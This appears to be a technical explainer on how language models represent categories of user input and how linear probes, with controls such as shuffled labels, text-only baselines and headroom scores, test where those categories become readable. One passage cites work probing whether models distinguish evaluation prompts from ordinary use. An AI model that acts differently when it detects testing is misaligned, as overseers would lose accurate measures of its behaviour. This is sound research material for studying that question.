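# How language models categorise user inputs, and how interpretability traces it

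## What happens to an input inside a language model, and what counts as categorising it?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with extra training in conversation. Before producing the first word of a reply, the model turns the user's message into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists dozens of times. The numbers come to carry information about what kind of message it is, for example that it asks for editing, concerns a job application and is harmless. Interpretability is the field that looks for such information inside models and tries to establish what effect it has.

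The distinctions a language model draws between inputs form during training. Developers choose the network's design, its training text and its training procedure, but they don't write the sorting rules. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Anthropic says the same about its own model, Claude, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Finding the distinctions after training requires access to a model's internal numbers, so most of the evidence comes from open models. These have up to about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which makes them much smaller than the largest commercial systems. Anthropic's studies of Claude are the main exception.

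### From the text to the position before the reply

Before a language model processes the message "Can you check my cover letter?", a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. These words are all common, so a typical English tokenizer would produce one token for each of the six words and one for the question mark. Tokenizers split rarer words into fragments. For example, one model discussed in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) received "Libertarian" as "Libert" and "arian".

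The seven tokens enter the model inside a chat template, a fixed set of extra tokens that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) prints in full a typical template, the one used by Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, a marker that closes the turn, a line that opens the assistant's turn and, when the model's thinking mode is off, an empty thinking block. The last token is a line break. It has no content of its own, but the model computes the first word of its reply from the numbers it holds at that position.

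The template is needed because a chat model still works by continuing text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says that all such models, chat-trained or not, "continue a sequence of tokens". A base model has only been pre-trained, which means it has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Given the cover-letter question, it might continue with a second question or a forum member's answer. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on instructions and good responses, so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation. Researchers often test both versions, because a category that already appears in the base model cannot have come from the later training.

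Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that training has attached to that token (4,096 numbers in Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta). The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. An activation is the list that the model holds for one token at one layer, and the token's place in the sequence is its position. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately, transforming what is there and often, according to Barez and colleagues, retrieving facts. Neither part overwrites the activation. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer ℓ

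$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where *h* stands for the activations and *h′* for the same activations once attention has made its addition. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) pictures one such stream at every position, all running in parallel. Only attention crosses from one to another.

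Attention combines information from different positions by weighted averaging. An attention head (a layer has many, side by side) computes a query vector for the position it is updating, and a key and a value vector for each position it can attend to. It then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the query. The weights sum to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) works through a toy case with the words "refund", "order" and "please". The weights at "please" are 30.9 percent for "refund", 44.0 percent for "order" and 25.1 percent for "please" itself. In the same way, attention at "letter" can bring in information from "cover", and the feed-forward block can turn the pair into a representation of a job-application document.

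An attention head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones, because a causal mask sets the weight on every later position to zero. *BOS Summary* (2026) explains that at the first token of the sequence, a head can attend only to that token. At "check", it can attend to "Can you check" and the opening of the template. The activations at "check" are therefore the same whether the message continues with "my cover letter?" or "whether this mushroom is poisonous?" They may support a guess about the rest of the message, but information about the whole message can exist only at its last token or later.

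This restriction can measurably reduce accuracy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) pasted each prompt in twice, so that every word of the second copy could draw on the whole of the first. They tested seven commercial models across 70 model-benchmark pairings, asking the models not to reason step by step. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 pairings and fell significantly in none. On one task, naming the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21 to 97 percent. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops brought no improvement, which rules out length as the cause. The gain mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this because such reasoning often begins by restating the question.

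Experiments on whole messages therefore focus on a few positions near the end. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, including the template, and finds different information at the two. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) uses the activation just before the reply. At that position, one last step converts the final layer's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token (perhaps "Of", the start of "Of course"), appends it to the sequence and runs again.

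### What happens at which depth

Early, middle and late layers are roughly the first, second and last thirds of a model's layers. The best-known account of how their work differs comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), in which Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two adjacent ones, and measured how much the predictions changed. Models usually kept 72 to 95 percent of their accuracy at predicting the next token, but deleting the first layer ruined the predictions in every model, and the last layers mattered more than the middle ones. From these results and further measurements on 16 models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they proposed four stages of processing.

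In *detokenization*, the earliest layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers falls mostly on nearby tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, one attention head in the first tenth of the layers carries information from the first pieces of a split word to its last piece.

The next stage, *feature engineering*, lasts until about the model's midpoint and builds up properties of the text that depend on context. As evidence, Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences (a river bank, a robbed bank). Accuracy climbed through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. They also ran intermediate activations through the model's output step, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In these layers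 the predictions were still spread over many tokens, so the meaning was present before the model strongly favoured any next token.

*Prediction ensembling* begins around the midpoint of the model, and the spread of predictions narrows from there. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common, and their number peaks at about 85 percent of the model's depth. *Residual sharpening* happens in the last few layers, where neurons that lower the probability of unlikely tokens come to outnumber those that raise probabilities. Running a block of late layers twice made the predictions even more confident.

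In the cover letter example, the model would first assemble the phrase "cover letter", then build something like "request to review a document", then turn that into candidate opening words, and finally narrow down the candidates.

The evidence is firmest for the first stage. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested it by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see its effect. They artificially split ordinary English words in two and compared splits where the model recovered the word with splits where it did not. In Llama 2-7B, copying the output of a single early attention block from a successful run into a failed one closed 53 percent of the gap between them. Across twelve models, recovery happened within the first 6 to 30 percent of layers. But early layers also use information from more distant tokens. A Google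 DeepMind team cut long prompts down to the last few tokens and found that early activations were similar to the originals but not identical, differing most at punctuation and common words such as "and". The team called this a soft specialisation.

The evidence is weaker for feature engineering, the stage that matters most for categories. The classifier result concerns the senses of single words in written sentences, and it shows where information is available but not whether later layers use it. A separate test would be needed to find out whether the type of a whole request follows the same curve.

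*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proposes a rival division into three phases: broad mixing between positions in the first fifth of the layers, compression with little mixing until about 85 percent of depth, and refinement after that. In the middle phase, many attention heads put their weight on the first token of the sequence, which has received nothing from the message because of the causal mask. If that is right, the model should gather much of the message into its final positions early. But *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama-type models can keep mixing heavily in the middle layers, so the boundary may depend on the architecture.

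Lad and colleagues call the four stages a hypothesis and warn that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages can occur in one layer at once, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) similarly treats such stages as coarse descriptions of messier activity among the components. The stages are still useful for deciding roughly where in a model to look.

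### Categories, and three claims about them

A category is any class that researchers assign to an input. The main kinds are these, with the cover-letter message as a running case.

| Kind of category | Example of a contrast | "Can you check my cover letter?" |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | medicine or sport | job applications |
| Genre | news report or poem | conversational request |
| Task | translation or logical reasoning | reviewing a text |
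| Harmfulness | a request for malware or for a recipe | harmless |
| Intent (what the sender wants to achieve) | wanting criticism or wanting praise | unclear from the words alone |
| Type of user | novice or expert | probably a job seeker |

Researchers choose the category labels, and the model may not use the same categories. Bouwens's *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* sorts 215 prompts into 16 task categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning. This experiment can show that activations differ between these categories, but not that the model divides tasks into the same sixteen. A classifier that picks out "reviewing a text" might be responding to something broader, such as any request that refers to a document, or to a distinction that has no English name. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept so that it need not match any category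 people can describe, but they note that research has mostly focused on concepts people can describe.

People often conflate three claims that need different evidence when they conclude that a model knows which requests are harmful because its activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

A category is *decodable* if a simple classifier can recover it from the activations. Researchers usually train a linear probe to do this, and they must check it against a classifier given only the input's words. Decodability shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether anything in the model depends on it.

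A model *uses* a category if changing its internal information about that category changes the output. Researchers test this by intervening on the activations, for example with activation patching or with steering, which adds a direction (a vector along which the category varies). Kwon shows that a category can be decodable from a model's activations without reliably affecting its replies. The messages came from people sharing something they had made, who wanted either appreciation or criticism. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe distinguished the two groups perfectly. Yet when people wanted appreciation, the model's replies matched what they wanted only 65 percent of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Steering raised the figure to 98 percent. Three of the six models in the main comparison had this gap, while the other three mostly gave people what they wanted without steering.

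*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) argues for a similar gap with system prompts, the instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. Across 14 models, probes identified which of five categories a system prompt belonged to with 97.8 percent accuracy on average, against 21 percent by chance. Safety instructions, however, hardly changed the pattern of similarities among the activations for different queries, and the paper concludes that models register these instructions without acting on them deeply. That inference is weaker than Kwon's because the similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, ignores any shift that is the same for every query. A safety instruction could alter the replies as steering does, by moving all the activations by one constant amount, and the measure would not change.

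Saying that the model *understands* the input is a stronger claim still. A spam filter that counts words holds a decodable category and uses it to sort emails, but hardly anyone would say it understands them. Researchers disagree about what else a language model would have to do. One proposed requirement is that it keep the same category when the input is reworded or translated. Another is that it draw the right conclusions from the category in cases unlike those in training.

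## How can a probe read a category from a layer, and what must it be checked against?

Researchers usually test whether a category can be decoded from a layer by training a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Alain and Bengio introduced the method for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared probes to thermometers because researchers can insert one at every layer without changing the network.

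### From labelled prompts to a layer curve

Suppose the question is whether a model's activations distinguish requests to review a text from requests to write one. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect several hundred prompts of each kind and label them.
2. Run every prompt through the model and save the activation at one chosen position, such as the last token before the reply, at every layer. For Llama 2-7B this gives 32 lists of 4,096 numbers per prompt.
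3. Take one layer and fit a classifier to the activations from about 80 percent of the prompts.
4. Count how often the classifier is right on the remaining prompts.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and plot accuracy against depth. The result is a layer curve.

The fourth step matters because a linear classifier with 4,096 input values can perfectly separate almost any thousand prompts, even if their labels are random. High accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the layer represents the category. Reporting the best of 32 layers creates a milder version of the same problem, since the highest score will be partly due to luck. Careful researchers choose the layer on a separate set of prompts and use the test set only once.

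In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the procedure on nine open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and nine datasets, with an 80/20 split. The probes quickly approached perfect accuracy on statements that place a city in a country, but they did not reliably pass 70 percent at any depth on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning.

### Two ways to find a direction

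The most common classifier is logistic regression, which turns an activation *h* into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in the activation, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for review requests and close to 0 for writing requests, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. *w* defines a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it. For more than two categories, researchers fit one set of weights per category.

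The alternative needs no training. Researchers average the activations of each class and subtract one average from the other:

$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

This is the difference-of-means direction, which some papers call the mass-mean direction. It works especially well on pairs of prompts that differ only in the category, because the subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

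The two methods can give very different directions. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first averages one higher for review requests than for writing requests, and the second averages the same for both. Longer messages raise both numbers equally, and the two classes have the same average length. The difference of means is then (1, 0), which is exactly the effect of the category. Logistic regression would settle near (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of length. That direction classifies better, but adding it to an activation would also lower the second number, which has nothing to do with the category.

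In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe this weakness of logistic regression and show how the methods are related. If data are unlimited and both classes vary in the same way, multiplying the difference of means by Σ⁻¹ gives the logistic direction. Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of a matrix that records how activations vary within the classes.

They also tested which direction has more effect on a model's answers. They trained probes on true and false statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary. In Llama 2-13B, adding the logistic direction closed 13 percent of the gap between the model's answers to false statements and its answers to true ones. Adding the difference-of-means direction closed 77 percent, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the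 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions had nearly equal effects, at 55 and 58 percent, and the logistic direction had more effect when they pushed true statements towards false.

A direction that separates two classes may not be the one the model relies on. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which concerns conflicts between system prompts and users, logistic regression and the difference of means both separated the classes cleanly. Yet the average cosine similarity between their directions was 0.069, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Logistic regression is a reasonable choice for measuring how well the classes can be decoded, and the difference of means is usually the better first choice for steering.

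### What each check catches

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, the standard review of the method's faults, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. Probes can score well even on a network with random weights. When Alain and Bengio placed probes in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers cut the probes' error from 8 to 2 percent.

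Belinkov lists further faults. A powerful classifier may learn the category on its own, a small dataset may represent the category badly, and researchers can find only the categories they thought to label. The main fault is that a probe shows only a correlation. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the network's task. Fixing this fault requires intervening on the activations, but checks on a probe's accuracy can rule out several other errors.

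The simplest check is to shuffle the existing labels among the prompts at random and repeat the whole procedure. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times and averages the scores. If 90 percent of the prompts are harmless, a probe that always answers "harmless" will be right 90 percent of the time. A probe trained on shuffled labels can do the same, which shows that the score isn't evidence that the layer encodes the category. Shuffling also shows how much of a score comes from picking a layer that did well by chance.

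A related check keeps the labels and replaces the probe's direction with a random one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance level. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of all six models. But a probe can pass both checks and still depend on a trivial cue, such as a word that appears in only one class.

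**Control tasks.** *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines how much a probe can memorise, using part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

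A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy could easily have come from memorisation, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first.

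Control tasks fit single words better than whole messages, as Belinkov notes, because a message rarely appears twice. For messages, researchers therefore have to choose another property that a probe might memorise. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B.

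A probe trained on prompts may memorise which dataset each prompt comes from instead of learning its category. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) reassigns category labels task by task, keeping all the prompts in a task together, and recomputes how well the categories separate. If an arbitrary grouping of tasks separates as well as the real one, the separation may reflect only the style of each task.

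*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Random word labels are easier to learn from activations that identify each word clearly, so selectivity partly reflects the activations too. Selectivity is best read as a warning sign rather than an exact correction.

A model computes its activations from the text, so any category in the activations must also be in the text in some form. A text-only baseline tests whether the category is obvious enough from the wording to be found without a language model. The baseline is a classifier that uses only counts of words or short runs of letters, known as n-grams.

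The comparison between a probe and its baseline should be fair. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* compresses the activations and the letter counts to 64 numbers per prompt each, then uses the same classifier and the same training and test prompts for both. The baseline can change the conclusion. For harmful requests, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that word counts were nearly as accurate as probes.

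Many datasets contain several versions of one prompt. If "Can you check my cover letter?" is in the training set and "Could you check my cover letter?" is in the test set, a probe can succeed by matching near-copies. Keeping all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split avoids this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does so by grouping prompts by their underlying question. A stricter split keeps whole templates or tasks out of training.

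A probe should be tested on datasets from other sources, because prompts from one source can share quirks that held-out prompts from that source won't reveal. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama 2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, while those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite direction. A probe trained on the first kind had probably learned whether the first number was larger, which coincides with truth in that set but with falsehood in the other. Training on both kinds removed this shortcut. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the resulting probes were over 95 percent accurate on statements about Spanish words, a topic absent from their training data.

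### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines these comparisons into one measure. The *floor* is how well a simple description of the input, such as its letter counts, predicts the category. The *ceiling* is how well the full input could possibly predict it. The distance between them is the *headroom*, and a probe's normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

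$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple description, 1 means it recovers everything that can be predicted from the input, and a negative score means it does worse than the description. The three quantities are accuracies when the target is a category and R² values when it is a number, such as a latitude. R² is the share of the target's variation that a prediction accounts for.

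Headroom can vanish if the floor rises because the wording alone identifies the category, as it would if every review request contained the word "check". It can also vanish if the ceiling falls because the input doesn't determine the category. For example, even a perfect reader would have to guess whether someone who writes "Can you check my cover letter?" hopes for criticism or praise.

Garg first tested the measure on small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the studies became noisier, the probe's R² for a key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of headroom recovered went from 78 to 82 percent. The activations still captured about as much of the information that remained, so the drop in R² reflected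 less informative data rather than a failure inside the model.

Garg then re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent, and the table shows results for three of them. Othello-GPT, in the middle rows, is a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip discs already on the board. Its floor comes from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips.

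| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide, from their names (R²) | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 70 to 77% |
| Location of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | at most 4% |
| Othello board as black, white or empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | below the floor |
| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
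| Truth of Spanish vocabulary statements, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |

Llama 2's activations carry much more information about world geography than the spelling of place names does, but for New York City the names alone predict location about as well, since many contain a borough or a street number. The evidence that probes detect truth is strong only when they are tested across datasets. Within the number comparisons, word and letter counts alone score 97 to 99 percent, so a probe's high score there is weak evidence. Probes for attributes of the user hardly improved on word counts.

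These percentages are approximate. Nobody knows the true ceiling for most language tasks, so Garg sets it to 1, which makes probes look worse than they are. Using a simple text-only classifier makes probes look better, because a stronger one would raise the floor. The measure also fails when the floor is far below chance. For example, a text classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every answer wrong when tested on "smaller than" ones, so Garg compares the raw scores in that case.

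Even when a probe only matches the floor, the activations might contain information that the text features lack. Conditional probing tests this by comparing a classifier given only the text features with one given both the text features and the activations. For the black-and-white version of the Othello board, adding the activations did not improve accuracy, which went from 0.768 to 0.767. For the mine-and-theirs version, accuracy rose from 0.808 to 0.989.

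### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher collects 1,000 prompts, half asking for a review of a text and half asking for a new text. At layer 14, a probe classifies 194 of 200 test prompts correctly, an accuracy of 0.97. With shuffled labels, accuracy drops to 0.50. These results alone would not show that the model has sorted the two kinds of request by layer 14.

The researcher then trains a classifier on word counts, and it gets 190 of the 200 right, or 0.95. Most review requests contain "check", "look over" or "feedback", and most writing requests contain "write" or "draft". The probe's advantage is four prompts. With the ceiling at 1, the headroom is 0.05 and the normalised score is

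$$U = \frac{0.97 - 0.95}{1 - 0.95} = 0.4$$

Even this 40 percent is unreliable, because with 200 test prompts the 95 percent interval for the baseline runs from about 0.92 to 0.98. A baseline of 0.92 would give a score of about 0.6, and a baseline of 0.98 would give −0.5. Garg warns that the normalised score is unstable when the headroom is this small and recommends comparing the raw accuracies. The model may well represent the task, but that comparison shows that this experiment can't distinguish such a representation from a list of telltale words.

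Better test prompts would help more than a better probe. The researcher could write prompts in which the telltale words no longer match the category, such as "Would a recruiter wince at this letter?" for a review and "Write me a checklist for moving house" for new text. Suppose the word counts now score 0.55, which leaves a headroom of 0.45. If the probe still scores 0.90, it recovers 78 percent of that headroom, which is real evidence that the activations carry more than vocabulary. A probe score of 0.58 would instead mean that the probe had learned the words.

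### How the readout changes the curve

Layer curves also depend on choices unrelated to the category. Token position has the largest effect, because the causal mask prevents an early token from carrying information about later ones. *Monkey Jump* (2026) probed for task labels at two layers and four positions. At the deeper layer, accuracy was 82 to 90 percent at the final token but 47 to 57 percent at the thirtieth token from the end.

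Small shifts in token position can also matter. Marks and Tegmark mostly read activations at the full stop ending each statement. When they read them at the last word instead, the main differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

Researchers can average the activations over all tokens (mean pooling) instead of choosing one position. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared such choices across 25 models and 13 datasets. The best layer was an early one in 61 percent of runs with mean pooling, but a late one in 67 percent of runs that used a special summary token at the start of the text. A likely reason is that averaging combines clues from individual words even at early layers, while a single position contains those clues only after attention has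 moved them there. Most of the models were small encoders, in which every token can attend to the whole text, so the exact depths may not carry over to chat models.

The choice of token position can also make information seem to vanish. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that, at the last token, test prompts and ordinary use were easiest to tell apart at early to middle depth in five of its six models. In Nemotron3-49B, last-token AUROC exceeded 0.7 only in the earliest layers and then stayed near chance. Averaging over tokens recovered a signal in the middle layers, so the information was still present at positions that the last-token readout had ignored.

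Averaging scores across tokens does not always help. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token and then applied them to every token. For sentiment, averaging the scores raised AUROC by no more than 0.015, which was not statistically significant. Using the highest-scoring token lowered performance, because a direction fitted at one position may not work at others.

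The best readout also depends on the amount of labelled data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared readouts of the last 64 positions in Qwen2.5 models on a true-or-false task. With 100 labelled examples, the last token alone gave the lowest error. With 10,000, a readout that learned how much weight to give each position did better in all three model sizes tested. It overtook the last token at 316 examples in the 32-billion-parameter model and at 3,162 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

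Normalisation is less visible in published curves. Researchers often standardise activations, shifting and rescaling each number so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the training prompts. This can change which boundary the probe finds, although it cannot change whether a straight boundary separates two classes, as *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out. Activations tend to grow with depth as each layer adds to the residual stream, and larger activations need smaller weights for the same prediction. Without standardisation, a fixed penalty on the weights therefore constrains probes less in later layers, which may explain part of a rising curve.

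Averaging activations over tokens can unintentionally rescale them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only at the end. The causal mask makes all their earlier activations identical, so averaging over tokens divides the final difference by the length of the prompt, which gives short prompts more weight. A difference-of-means probe classified 66 percent of statements as true with that scaling and 55 percent without it. A shuffled-label control should have averaged 0.5. It averaged 0.498 at the final token but 0.474 with token averaging, which hinted at the problem.

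Compressing the activations first seems to do less harm. Many researchers use principal component analysis to keep only the directions along which activations vary most. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), peak accuracy stayed within five percentage points whether the probe received 4 or 64 of these components. As with the means and standard deviations, researchers have to calculate the components from the training prompts alone, or information about the test prompts leaks into the probe.

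## At what depth do the topic and the task of a prompt become readable?

By the middle layers of a language model, linear probes can usually recover information such as what a text's words refer to, how they relate to one another and often what task the text sets. Researchers have also tried to rank categories by the depth at which they become readable. A ranking might place sentiment several layers before logical reasoning, for instance. These rankings have mostly changed with the model, the preprocessing or the definition of depth.

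In an early study from 2024, Jin and colleagues proposed *concept depth*, the hypothesis that models acquire complex concepts in deeper layers than simple ones. They plotted probe accuracy by layer and marked two points on each curve. The jumping point is the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before, and the converging point is where accuracy largely stops changing. Probes for film-review sentiment, sarcasm and statements about cities improved suddenly at intermediate layers, while probes for hate speech and the factual claims in CommonClaim levelled off earlier. On StrategyQA and a set of coin-flip puzzles, which both require reasoning, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. Larger models in a family tended to converge at a smaller fraction of their depth.

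The link between complexity and depth is weaker than the hypothesis's name suggests. Jin and colleagues classed datasets as easy partly because probes did well on them at shallow or middle depth, so the hypothesis is partly true by definition. They also measured difficulty separately by asking three chat models the questions, but the resulting ranking doesn't match the depths at which the probes levelled off. The chat models averaged 94 percent on film reviews and 65 percent on CommonClaim, yet the probes levelled off earlier on CommonClaim. Probe accuracy can level off early because there is little information for the probe to find.

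### From single words to analogies

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, used short artificial texts, whose complexity is easier to control. The simplest had two words, such as "An apple". Linear classifiers had to predict from Llama-3.2-3B's activations whether each of 300 objects had properties that people had listed for it, such as being edible.

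The next texts each paired two items. In one experiment, the classifier predicted how likely people thought an object was to appear in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm. In another, it predicted whether an animal would eat a food, from texts like "A leaf and a deer". Bogdan trained this classifier on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse. Every food changes its label between the two groups, so a classifier that had only memorised the foods would fail.

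The most complex texts were analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". In the hard version of the test, the classifier had to distinguish these from copies with the last two nouns swapped. Both halves of a swapped copy still contain a related pair, so only comparing the halves reveals the error.

| What the classifier predicts | Model | Layers where accuracy peaks | Share of depth |
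|---|---|---|---|
| Property of one object | Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 2 to 7 | 7 to 25% |
| Relation between two items | Llama-3.2-3B | 8 to 12 | 29 to 43% |
| Validity of an analogy | Llama-3.2-3B | 10 to 15 | 36 to 54% |
| Relations and analogies, first peak | Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers) | 12 to 16 | 15 to 20% |
| Relations and analogies, second peak | Llama-3.3-70B | 25 to 33 | 31 to 41% |

In the small model, the peaks come in the expected order, although relations and analogies overlap. Each curve declines after its peak, as the curve for word senses did in the work behind the four-stage account of depth.

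The layer at which a fact peaks depends on its distance from the token being read, as well as on its complexity. Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after each text and read the activation at the last filler word. The classifiers still recovered facts about the opening sentence well above chance, but in deeper layers than without the filler. Filler placed before the text made almost no difference. A simple fact about two words can therefore peak late because attention has to carry it a long way. Similarly, if someone mentions a cover letter in the first line of a long message, the topic may peak later at the final token than it would in a one-line request.

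The order is even less clear in the 70-billion-parameter model, where information about relations and analogies peaks twice, with a clear dip between the peaks. The dip coincides with a rise in information about texts buried behind filler, so Bogdan speculates that one series of layers might handle the current phrase and another the wider context. The double peak may not be due to the model's size, because the comparison includes only two models and the larger one is also a later version with instruction tuning.

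### Genre and type of task

Genre is closer to what a reader would call the kind of text. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) studied genre in Mistral-7B, an open model. They had the instruction-tuned version write texts in response to 669 prompts. GPT-4 split the texts into nearly 4,000 passages and labelled each one as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code, and people removed passages with wrong labels. A second dataset came from CORE, a corpus of web pages, and had eight categories, including news report, opinion and personal blog.

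They averaged the activations over each passage and trained several kinds of simple classifier at every layer. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, which combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class, and gives all classes equal weight. Scores rose with depth on both datasets, and the best classifiers reached 0.98 on the model's own texts and 0.71 on CORE.

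The gap between 0.98 and 0.71 is probably a better guide to real messages than either number. Code and narrative differ in almost every line, while an opinion piece and a blog post can share most of their vocabulary and style. The artificial set may also be easy because each prompt produced about six passages, and a classifier can match passages from the same text if they fall on both sides of the split.

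As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same classifiers on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights. The classifiers scored higher with the trained model on both datasets, so the model's training contributes something to the result. Measuring how well the words alone predict genre would require a text-only baseline.

Vocabulary may also explain results at greater depth. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to name the input token from its activation. The probes did worst in roughly the middle half of the network and partly recovered in later layers. According to the paper, a category readable in the middle layers may still depend on particular words, because wording may still influence activations from which a linear probe can no longer recover the exact token.

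Bouwens came closest to studying the type of task, training 128 probes, one for each layer of four instruction-tuned models, on 215 prompts in 16 categories. Some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable in earlier layers than others. The models differed more in their late layers, and in Mistral-7B, for example, accuracy dropped towards the end.

Bouwens then checked whether the order of the 16 categories depended on the preprocessing. The main analysis used standardised activations. With raw activations, the order had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the original, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. When Bouwens rescaled every activation to the same length, the correlation was 0.101. The prompts hadn't changed, so most of the detailed order must depend on the preprocessing.

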